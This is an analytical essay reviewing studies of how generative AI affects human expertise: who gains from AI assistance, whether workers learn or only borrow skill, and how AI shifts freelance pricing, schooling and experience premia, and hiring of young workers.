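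In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found signs of the same problem across 718 firms. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but colleagues took longer to review it and sent more of it back for changes, so the firms' software output grew less than the programmers' productivity. When agents write the code, output is limited by the people who can tell whether it is right.

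### Who has to judge the answer

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) proposes one explanation for why AI sometimes narrows and sometimes widens the gap between weaker and stronger performers. It is the "judgment burden", the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. Checking an answer takes knowledge, time and confidence, and weaker performers have less of these. Stronger performers therefore gain more when learners must check the output themselves, while weaker performers gain more when someone else has already checked it, because the AI then gives them what they lacked.

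The explanation fits the clearest cases. The customer support tool drew on the chats of the company's best agents, so its suggestions already contained much of the judgment. In Kenya, each business owner had to work out alone which of two dozen suggestions suited their business.

Dang and Nguyen tested the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. One exam covers both halves of the course, with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25 the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which works only from documents the user uploads, to make podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides for the second half. A tutor the students knew checked everything and had the faulty parts redone. The students received the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year had 85 students.

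In UK universities, 60% is the boundary for an upper-second degree, which many graduate employers require. Here that meant 30 marks out of 50.

| Share of students below 30 marks | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the course, never any AI materials | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| Second half, with checked AI materials in 2024/25 | 23.5% | 10.6% |

The materials reduced the share of students below the boundary by 24.7 percentage points in a difference-in-differences analysis. The average gain was 2.34 marks, and about three-quarters of it came from the lowest fifth of students. Dang and Nguyen found no effect on the share of students below any mark higher than 31. The average gain loses statistical significance if they leave out a few of the earlier year's weakest students, but the result at the boundary holds.

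Nearly half of that result comes from lower marks in the first half of the course. The students of 2024/25 may have been weaker, in which case the materials protected them from a similar drop in the second half. Or they may have moved revision time to the second half, where the new materials were, which would produce the same pattern even if they learned no more overall. Such a shift should have made marks in the two halves less closely related. They became more closely related, but that change could be due to chance.

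The experiment also has no group that received the same materials unchecked. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that extra podcasts and quizzes might help weak students regardless of who made them or whether anyone checked them. The results are therefore consistent with the judgment burden, but the experiment does not test its central claim.

The tutor spent about half an hour a week on checking, or two and a half hours in all, and almost all the rest of the work was free. One expert's judgment served 85 students and could have served 300 with the same effort.

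### What would refute the explanation

A common summary is that AI narrows gaps between experts and novices where the tool supplies sound judgment, and widens them where the user must frame the problem and check the answer. Three of the other studies fit this explanation less well. At IG, the technology specialists planned their articles about as well as the analysts and fell behind only when writing them. The explanation holds only if what matters is whether a person can recognise a good result, which may be easier with an outline than with a finished article.

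In Texas, prior knowledge did not predict who gained, although people who know about language models should find it easier to check answers about them. In the programming experiment, agents evened out performance on the first task even though users had to accept or reject the code themselves. This may be because the agent's code was usually right, so users had few errors to catch.

Each of these repairs is reasonable, but together they could easily make the explanation impossible to refute. Whenever AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, a defender can say that the tool's judgment must have been sound. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how reliable the AI's output is, and establish who checks it, before they find out who gains.

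Dang and Nguyen suggest the experiment that would most directly test their explanation, which is that checked AI materials help weak students because of the checking. A university would randomly assign students to a checked or an unchecked version of the same materials. If the explanation is right, weak students should gain less from the unchecked version, or nothing. If they gained as much, the checking would not be what helps them.

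The Kenyan result needs a different test, in which an experienced local adviser goes through the suggestions and sends each owner only the three that suit her business. If weaker owners still lost money, the cause would be something other than choosing poorly among the suggestions, such as a lack of capital or difficulty carrying out good advice.

Better models will provide another test of the judgment-burden explanation. If it is right, gaps should narrow as AI becomes able to work out which advice fits a particular business, because users will have less to judge. In Jiang and Wang's model, gaps can instead narrow at first and then widen once AI improves at conceptual work.

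METR has already tried a design that could help decide between them. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot compared models rather than people, but repeating it with both novices and experts could show whether the stronger model narrows the gap between them.

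## Do people who work with AI gain expertise or only borrow it?

The patent attorney Brian Mitchell used one generative AI tool to draft his proposed readings of a patent's terms and a second to review the draft. Kline (2026) reports in *In re Mitchell* that wrong citations still reached the district court.

Anyone can look up a citation, but noticing subtler faults takes a trained reader. A patent claim, the sentence that sets out what a patent protects, can read smoothly and still be so narrow that a competitor can easily design around it. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that guidance the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in 2024 requires the people who file an application to check whatever AI wrote for them.

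An inventor who gets a patent claim from a chatbot but cannot tell whether it is any good has only borrowed expertise. The difference between borrowing expertise and gaining it affects its price. If working with AI teaches novices to judge claims, that skill becomes less scarce. If they only borrow the skill, the supply of drafts grows but the number of people who can judge them does not, and those people may become more valuable. They would become scarcer still if AI kept novices from learning what they would otherwise have learned.

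To tell whether people gain expertise or only borrow it, researchers have to test them without the AI. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* reports a trial of 573 consultants in which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of them ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT could not do the tasks by itself. The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher on three tasks than those without it, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards, the researchers found no sign that using ChatGPT had made the consultants better at answering technical questions without it. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens people only while they wear it. But few people would learn data science from a handful of tasks, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of months of daily use.

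### Three months with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Patent work suits the question because it takes years of supervised practice to learn, and other specialists can grade a draft without knowing who wrote it.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes how the trial was designed. The researchers invited 24 firms that regularly handle patents for Google, and 11 joined. Within each firm, they randomly assigned about two-thirds of the lawyers to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool. InFlow could rewrite a selected passage, add text at a chosen point, comment on a draft from an expert's or a reader's point of view, and look for inconsistencies. The other lawyers kept their usual legal software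 and got InFlow when the trial ended.

The lawyers did three graded tasks. About ten days in, they wrote part of a patent for an imaginary invention, using the inventor's notes and drawings. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention. Lawyers with InFlow could use it for both drafts. In the last task, also at 90 days, every lawyer worked without AI to correct a draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses. Some of the errors were what patent lawyers call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow what a patent covers.

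Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored it for accuracy, clarity, completeness, how well it would stand up in court, and how skilfully it kept the claims broad. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.47 to 0.59), so experts differ a good deal about what makes a good patent.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 43 | 90 |
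| Finished the first draft | 35 | 70 |
| Finished the second draft | 31 | 67 |
| Finished the review, which nobody did with AI | 29 | 62 |
| Junior lawyers among those who finished the review | 7 | 17 |

AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 SD after ten days and 0.38 SD after 90 days. The first gain equals about ten percentile points among the lawyers without AI. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers. AI therefore narrowed the gap between them in assisted work, as it did in customer support.

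The review gave a different result. Seniors who had worked with AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. Juniors who had worked with AI were no better on average than other juniors, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes more strong scores and more weak scores among them. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people with a grounding in the field improved their own skills.

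### What seven junior lawyers can show

The result for juniors rests on 24 people, only seven of whom had worked without AI. A rough calculation shows how little that can settle. If scores in each group have a spread of one SD, luck in who ends up in which group gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of

√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 SD

A measured gain of zero is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere between a loss and a gain of about 0.9 SD. The same calculation for the 67 seniors gives a standard error of about 0.26 SD, so their lead of 0.45 SD is only fairly secure. The difference between the seniors' gain and the juniors' is smaller than its standard error of about 0.52 SD. An analysis that allows for differences between firms could be more precise, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the lawyers who had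 used AI were 0.32 SD ahead on the review overall. The trial is reasonable evidence that three months with AI did not make lawyers worse reviewers on average, but weak evidence that juniors learn less from AI than seniors do.

The split among the juniors is no more certain, because with seven people in the comparison group, one or two unusual scores could create or hide a difference in spread.

The trial also did not measure how well lawyers reviewed drafts before they got the AI. Its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), called for up to 350 participants and two reviews, one soon after the lawyers joined and one three months later. Random assignment makes an earlier score unnecessary in a large group, but among seven people, one gifted reviewer can move the average a lot, and no one could detect this from the data.

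The choice of task also matters. The lawyers reviewed a draft, which the researchers describe as close to seniors' everyday work. Juniors mostly write drafts, but nobody tested whether they had become better or worse at writing one alone. Lawyers who use AI also spend less time writing and more time checking, so seniors may have gained simply by practising the skill that the test measured. The draft was also AI-generated, and three months with InFlow may have taught seniors what AI-written patents tend to get wrong.

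According to Lichtenberg's article, Google conducted the trial and paid its direct costs. Autor's six co-authors are Google employees, he holds a visiting fellowship there, and the law firms depend on Google for work. According to the registration, the group with AI was twice as large partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals". Google has an obvious interest in the finding that AI improves drafts but much less in the finding that young lawyers learn nothing from its tool, so the funding gives no particular reason to doubt the second finding.

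### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly by using a tool that none of the participants knew. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two small features with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

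The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The AI users did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and, above all, finding bugs. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves, which may be why they were better at debugging afterwards.

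The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the engineers into six ways of using the assistant. Engineers who had it write all the code, or kept giving it their errors to fix, mostly scored below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves scored 65% or more, as did those who had the assistant write code and then asked it to explain. Each group had only a few people. The engineers also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have done well on the quiz anyway.

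The study came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result. But it covers about an hour of work with an unfamiliar library. Working programmers use a library for months, and someone who hands the first task to AI may still learn from later ones.

### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

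People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had not used it solved 73% and skipped 11%. Much of this gap probably arose because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, because the AI had solved problems for people who could not. As a result, the AI group kept more of its weakest solvers.

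Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed a second experiment to avoid it. They tested 667 people on easy fractions before anyone used AI, and excluded people based only on that test and the attention check. Similar shares of both groups dropped out. People who had used AI then solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others, a gap of six percentage points (0.19 SD), down from 16 in the first experiment. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension with 201 people, found an effect in the same direction as the first.

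The loss in performance looks real but small, and the claim that people give up sooner is less certain. People who have just lost a source of instant answers may be annoyed, and with no reward for trying, annoyance is enough to make them skip questions. Liu and colleagues did not retest the participants a day later.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal.

| Second experiment | Share of participants with AI | Final problems solved |
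|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Never had AI | | 77% |

People who asked the AI for answers scored 12 percentage points lower than people who never had it, but much of that gap could come from differences between the people rather than from asking for answers. People who had the AI and ignored it scored 12 points higher than people who never had it, although both groups had worked the problems out for themselves. Most of that difference must come from the kind of person who ignores the AI. The people who asked for answers and the people without AI had scored similarly on an easy test beforehand, but three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard people will try on difficult ones.

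### When the AI teaches

In *Learning Not Cheating*, Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) had some people practise writing cover letters with an AI tool and others practise alone, then tested everyone without AI. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters, even though they had spent less time and effort practising. People asked to predict the outcome had expected AI to hinder learning. In a further experiment, people who only saw a letter that the AI had written for them learned about as much as people who had practised with the tool.

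Other evidence also suggests that people who work with AI gain expertise. The customer support agents who had followed their tool's suggestions for several months still worked faster during outages, and the Texas students who studied with ChatGPT outscored the others on an exam taken without it. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz, interviewed in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, describes law students who used AI early in a task and then did better at later work without it. He thinks lawyers are well placed to use AI because their training consists of asking hard questions and looking for counterarguments.

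Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the AI's output shows the learner. A finished cover letter shows everything that makes it good, including how it opens, how it links the applicant's experience to the job, and what it leaves out, so a reader can copy those features the next day. A customer support reply is similar, since an agent can see how a good colleague would calm an angry customer. The answer to a fraction problem, however, doesn't show how to solve it. Code is somewhere in between. It contains the method, but a programmer who only wants it to run doesn't need to read it, as the engineers who handed everything over to the AI seem to have found.

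This narrows the common advice to ask AI for explanations rather than answers. People learned to write cover letters from the AI's answers, but students did not learn mathematics that way, and there the advice has better support than surveys of how people used AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in the exam that followed. Students with the hints did better still in practice, and about as well as students without AI in the exam. Because the assignment was random, the students' characters cannot explain the difference. The hints prevented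 the harm but did not make students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did.

The effect of prior skill is less clear. In the patent trial, it seemed to determine who learned, but the numbers are small. Among the Texas students, prior knowledge did not predict who gained. In Argentina, people with less schooling understood a problem slightly better after solving it with AI than after solving it alone, but one problem cannot test expertise. Skill plausibly matters most where the learner carries what Dang and Nguyen call the judgment burden. For example, a senior lawyer who strikes "essential" from a claim is using knowledge she already has, while a junior who leaves the word in is getting used to overlooking it.

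### Where the next experts come from

Even if AI slows learning only a little, the effect could build up over a career. Hassan Afrouzi and co-authors have modelled an economy in which people learn by doing the tasks that machines take over. Junior lawyers, for example, traditionally drafted simple claims for paying clients and learned from a senior colleague's corrections. When AI drafts those claims, the client pays less, but the junior loses the training unless someone provides it separately.

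A hypothetical example shows why such a loss would be slow to appear. Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year, and after seven years 600 of them can judge other people's work. Each stays for another 30 years, so the profession has 18,000 such experts. Then the profession adopts AI, and only 400 of each new 1,000 reach that level.

The number of experts stays the same for seven years, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time started training before AI arrived. After that, 600 experts retire each year and 400 replace them. Twelve years after AI arrived, 17,000 remain, a fall of about 6%, and the number settles at 12,000 only after 37 years. If AI also makes each expert 25% more productive, the profession's output is higher for roughly the first two decades but eventually falls below where it started, because 12,000 experts then do the work of 15,000. AI would have to make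 each expert 50% more productive to make up for the missing 6,000.

The think tank Brookings has similarly argued that today's gains from AI rest on expertise people built before it existed. The evidence fits this well. The support tool learned from chats the company's best agents had written unaided. Every senior in the patent trial had at least seven years' experience by early 2026, so all had started practising by 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of having learned the trade without AI. Seniors may also differ from juniors because weaker lawyers tend to leave the profession early.

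Employers could prevent the loss by paying for the training that work used to supply, for example by having junior lawyers draft a claim before they see the AI's version. But a competitor can then hire those lawyers without having paid to train them, so each firm would prefer that others do the training. If firms also hire fewer young people, fewer will begin to learn.

Several things could keep the loss small. If experts became scarcer, their pay would rise, and more people would work to become experts. AI could also do some of the teaching, as it did with cover letters. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, which includes learning on the job, losing the learning from easier tasks lowers average wages by only about 3%, far less than AI raises them in other ways. That estimate assumes people learn from any task slightly above their level. It would be too low if the simple tasks that AI automates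 first teach something that no later task can.

The profession may also need fewer people to judge AI's work. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said in October 2026 that AI was rapidly getting better at writing patent applications, and that experienced attorneys often preferred the AI's work in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. The lawyers in the trial had an older tool, which ran on models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If later systems can reliably find their own mistakes, an inventor would not need any expertise to use them safely, and the loss of human judgment would matter much less. For now, though, the blind tests still relied on experienced attorneys to judge the applications.

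ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the first lawyers to have had it since they began practicing will reach seven years' experience, the trial's threshold for a senior lawyer, at the end of 2029.

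## Has the price of human expertise fallen?

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, choosing ones whose answers nobody could look up or guess. One problem gives equations that an earlier paper worked out for five dimensions and asks for the corresponding result in four, which took an author of the earlier paper about a day to get. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

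OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run its own code, solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem attempted. A physicist paid $50 an hour would cost $400 for an eight-hour day, about 170 times Astra's cost per problem. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists checked again, they found the errors in their own solutions.

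That price covers only part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing and state it precisely. A buyer also has to know which system to trust. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost only 75 cents a problem but got just 27 right, and a buyer who could not check the answers would not know which ones were correct.

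Expert calculations have therefore become far cheaper when a machine does them. It is harder to establish whether human experts now earn less, because most of them sell their time rather than individual answers.

### What clients pay freelancers for

Clients buy expertise by the piece on Upwork, a website where they hire freelancers for short contracts in fields such as translation, accounting and programming. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to look for the effect that Fukui and colleagues modelled, in which employers come to see one worker as much like another.

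A freelancer's profile on Upwork shows her description of herself, her credentials, her reputation on the site and her hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang studied how much each of these helped to predict the number of contracts she won, and whether that changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of a profile is text, so they used a language model to turn each part into a list of 384 numbers, much as Autor and Thompson had done with descriptions of tasks. This way they didn't have to decide in advance which degrees or phrases matter.

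For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang fitted a regression that predicted a freelancer's contracts from all four kinds of information. They then divided the credit for the prediction among the four using the Shapley value, which averages how much each kind adds over every possible order of adding them. For an example with two kinds, suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. The regression predicts 2.2 for an editor given only her hourly rate, 3 given only her reviews, and 3.4 given both. The reviews add 1 contract if they come first and 1.2 if they come after the rate, so their credit is the average, 1.1, and the rate gets the remaining 0.3.

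Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare work such as translation, much of which language models can do, with work such as photography, where the models are of little use.

| Most exposed work compared with unexposed work | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Credit to self-description, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
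| Credit to hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with stronger profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

The credits add up to the number of contracts the regression predicts, so when clients hire fewer translators, the total credit must fall by about as much. The 7.8% therefore doesn't show that clients care less about a freelancer's background. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, and regard the split, in which the freelancer's background lost credit while her price gained some, as the real finding.

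But the split may also arise because some parts of a profile show a worker's occupation more clearly than others. A translator's description, job history and reviews all show that she is a translator, while her hourly rate hardly does. Once clients need fewer translators, a regression covering every kind of work will predict fewer contracts from these descriptions, histories and reviews, even if clients still choose between two translators exactly as before.

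The last two rows of the table are better evidence because they compare freelancers with one another. Freelancers whose profiles had brought in the most work before ChatGPT lost more of their lead in exposed fields than in other fields. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, mostly in the final year. It would have moved towards more expensive ones if clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

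These effects are small. A freelancer in the most exposed work who used to win 20 contracts a year would lose one or two. Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile and hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so they missed freelancers who had already closed their accounts. If the hardest-hit freelancers left the site, the true fall in demand was larger. With only one rate per freelancer, Siddiq and Zhang can show that clients moved towards cheaper freelancers, but not that any freelancer cut their rate. Rates on the site seem to have been fairly stable.

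Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used Upwork data to study the first months of generative AI. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary, freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and earnings, and top freelancers lost more than others. That fits the argument that AI erodes the premium on expertise, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that the estimates for high-quality freelancers were not always statistically significant.

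Skilled freelancers do better where AI complements their work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell, especially for short jobs, but skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning got more work while novices got less.

Knowing how to use AI does not seem to raise a freelancer's hourly price much either. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared Upwork postings that involve AI with other postings for the same kind of work in the same month. Fixed budgets were 52% larger for the AI-related projects, and clients bought 41% more hours on hourly contracts, but the hourly rate they offered was only about 1.5% higher. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have reason to emphasise that AI creates work for freelancers. Their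 comparison also cannot show a fall in rates that affected both kinds of work equally.

The same study suggests why the remaining freelancers' pay is an incomplete measure of what their skill is worth. Content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but about 1.3% of Upwork postings. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. A shop owner who now gets her product descriptions from ChatGPT no longer pays a writer, and the clients who still hire one may want something that ChatGPT does badly. The average rate for human writing could then hold steady or rise while most buyers pay almost nothing for the same kind of text.

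### What employers pay for schooling and experience

Most experts earn salaries, which change more slowly than freelance rates. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) examines how much more Americans earn for each extra year of schooling or experience.

They use schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge, such as tax rules or the steps of an operation, and experience as a rough measure of tacit knowledge, such as a surgeon's feel for when the tension in a tissue is wrong.

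In one model, AI gives everyone in an occupation the same additional codified knowledge. Suppose a tax adviser with a degree has 14 units of it and a colleague without one has 10, a lead of 40%. If AI gives each of them 6 more, they have 20 and 16, and the lead shrinks to 25%. The adviser with the degree knows as much as before, but her employer has less reason to pay extra for that knowledge. Judgment gained through practice becomes more valuable, as long as people need it to use codified knowledge well. Experience with methods that AI has replaced loses value.

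To test this, they used about 650,000 pay records from 2018 to June 2026, taken from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, including lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, including truck drivers and waiters. They report changes in log points, each roughly 1% of pay.

| Value of one more year of | Change after ChatGPT, exposed compared with unexposed occupations |
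|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.55 log points |
| Experience, for someone with 3 years | +0.26 |
| Experience, for someone with 15 years | about 0 |
| Experience, for someone with 25 years | −0.12 |

The value of a year of schooling fell from 7.5 log points to 6.9 in the exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the others. Over four years of university, that fall would cut a graduate's pay lead over a colleague in the same occupation who left school at 18 from about 35% to about 32%.

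It is less clear that AI caused this fall. The survey does not record very high earnings exactly, which affects 11.5% of the records in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the others. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these top earners as earning at least a certain amount. When they instead treated the government's substitute figures since 2023 as actual earnings, the fall in the value of schooling shrank from 0.55 log points to 0.09. They consider that check too harsh, because it gives everyone at the top the same wage and so hides any difference that schooling makes there. That objection is fair, and applying the same cap on earnings in every year gives a fall of 0.53 log points. But a working paper by Absawy (2026), which used the same survey and handled top earners differently, found that the premium for education had risen. The fall is weak evidence about expertise if it depends on how researchers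 treat the best-paid people.

The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. An effect of AI should grow as the technology improves and spreads, but the largest estimated fall in the value of schooling, 0.91 log points, came in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The yearly estimates are imprecise, so this may be noise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also compared two groups of occupations with little exposure to AI and found a fall of similar size, although that fall began before ChatGPT's release.

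Their results on experience held up in more of the checks. A year of experience became more valuable early in a career, so people with a few years' practice pulled ahead of complete beginners. If the published estimates are right, a worker with ten years' experience in an exposed occupation gained about 2% relative to someone just starting.

This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners learned at school before it replaces what their seniors learned at work. Autor, however, argues that AI also picks up tacit knowledge, as the customer support tool seems to have done. If AI supplies much tacit knowledge, the early years of experience should lose value rather than gain it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a much weaker gain when they used another common measure of AI exposure, so their data do not settle the disagreement.

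Other studies find little change in pay overall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish administrative records and ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1%. Earnings could still have risen for some workers and fallen for others.

### When employers cannot see the skill

An employer may pay a skilled person less because AI has made her skill less useful, or because the employer can no longer tell that she has it. Pay data alone cannot show which reason applies. Cover letters can help isolate the second, because AI made them easy to write without changing how well the applicant does the job.

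In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to a job. Employers could not tell which applicants had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million letters from that year for jobs in programming and internet marketing. The tool most improved the letters of people who had previously tailored theirs least, so it narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers could not tell the difference.

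*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on the same freelancing site, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering her bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted that she would finish the job successfully, because abler people put more effort into their applications. After language models spread, tailored proposals no longer predicted success, and employers became much less willing to pay for them.

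Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before language models, but with no way for freelancers to show their ability through writing. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Freelancers' skills were the same in both versions, but the able ones lost work because employers could not identify them, and because they tended to need higher pay and so could not compete on price.

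The real market changed less than the simulated one. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or what they paid them. Employers relied more on the site's score of a freelancer's past work, which is harder to fake, and the score's correlation with replies rose by 22%. However, Galdin and Silbert estimate that features such as reputation account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so reputation is a poor substitute. It also favours freelancers with a record on the site over newcomers.

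Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation had come to count for less on Upwork, which seems to contradict Cui and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Cui and colleagues measured how employers chose among applicants for particular jobs over a few months in 2023. Siddiq and Zhang's measure falls whenever demand for a whole category of work falls, and their data run to 2026, when clients may have cared less about who did the work.

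Part of what looks like commoditisation on Upwork could therefore be a failure of signals. A client who cannot tell a good copywriter from a mediocre one will choose the cheaper one, even if the good one would have served her much better. An experiment could test this by having clients pay several applicants to do a short trial task under supervision. Good copywriters should regain their premium after the trial if only the signal has failed, but not if AI has made everyone's copy equally good.

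### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employers in the United States have been hiring fewer novices in the occupations where AI can do the most. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI helps novices most, as the experiments in customer support and writing suggest.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew.

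The gap between exposed and other occupations came from hiring. The firms did not dismiss more young people than before, and departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay hardly changed. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to AI exposure, although people of all ages who stayed with their employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs.

These findings are compatible with the experiments. An experiment on people who already have jobs cannot show how many people their employer will hire later. The support agents resolved 15% more problems an hour once they had the tool. If customers bring the company the same number of problems as before, it needs 13% fewer hours of work, which it can cut most easily by not replacing people who leave. New agents also learned the job much faster, so the company would need fewer recruits in training to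 maintain its service.

A novice can also improve greatly with AI and still add little to it. Suppose a junior analyst's reports are worth $50 each without AI and $90 with it, while the AI alone produces reports worth $85. AI raises the value of each of her reports by $40, but she adds only $5 to what her employer could get from the AI alone. The Argentine participants who pasted the assistant's text in full were in much the same position. Novices also lose in Ide and Talamàs's model when a basic AI can work alone.

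Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use. Where people mostly used it to help with their own work, young people's employment did not fall in the same way, and workers in their forties did slightly better.

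Employment also seems to depend on the kind of knowledge an occupation requires. Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young people is no longer statistically significant after allowing for how many of an occupation's workers have degrees, so it may reflect a weaker market for graduates in general.

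Physics has a small version of the same problem. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects for new researchers until recently, because a student could learn a technique while producing an original result. A supervisor can now get the result for $2.33, so the only reason left to assign such a problem is to train the student.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap, though it persists in their data after they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and after they adjust for remote work and the rise in interest rates. They estimate that young people's employment fell by 18% in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9% after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment is right if graduates are struggling because the pandemic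 left them less well prepared, but it wrongly removes part of AI's effect if they are struggling because AI is replacing the codified knowledge they learned at university.

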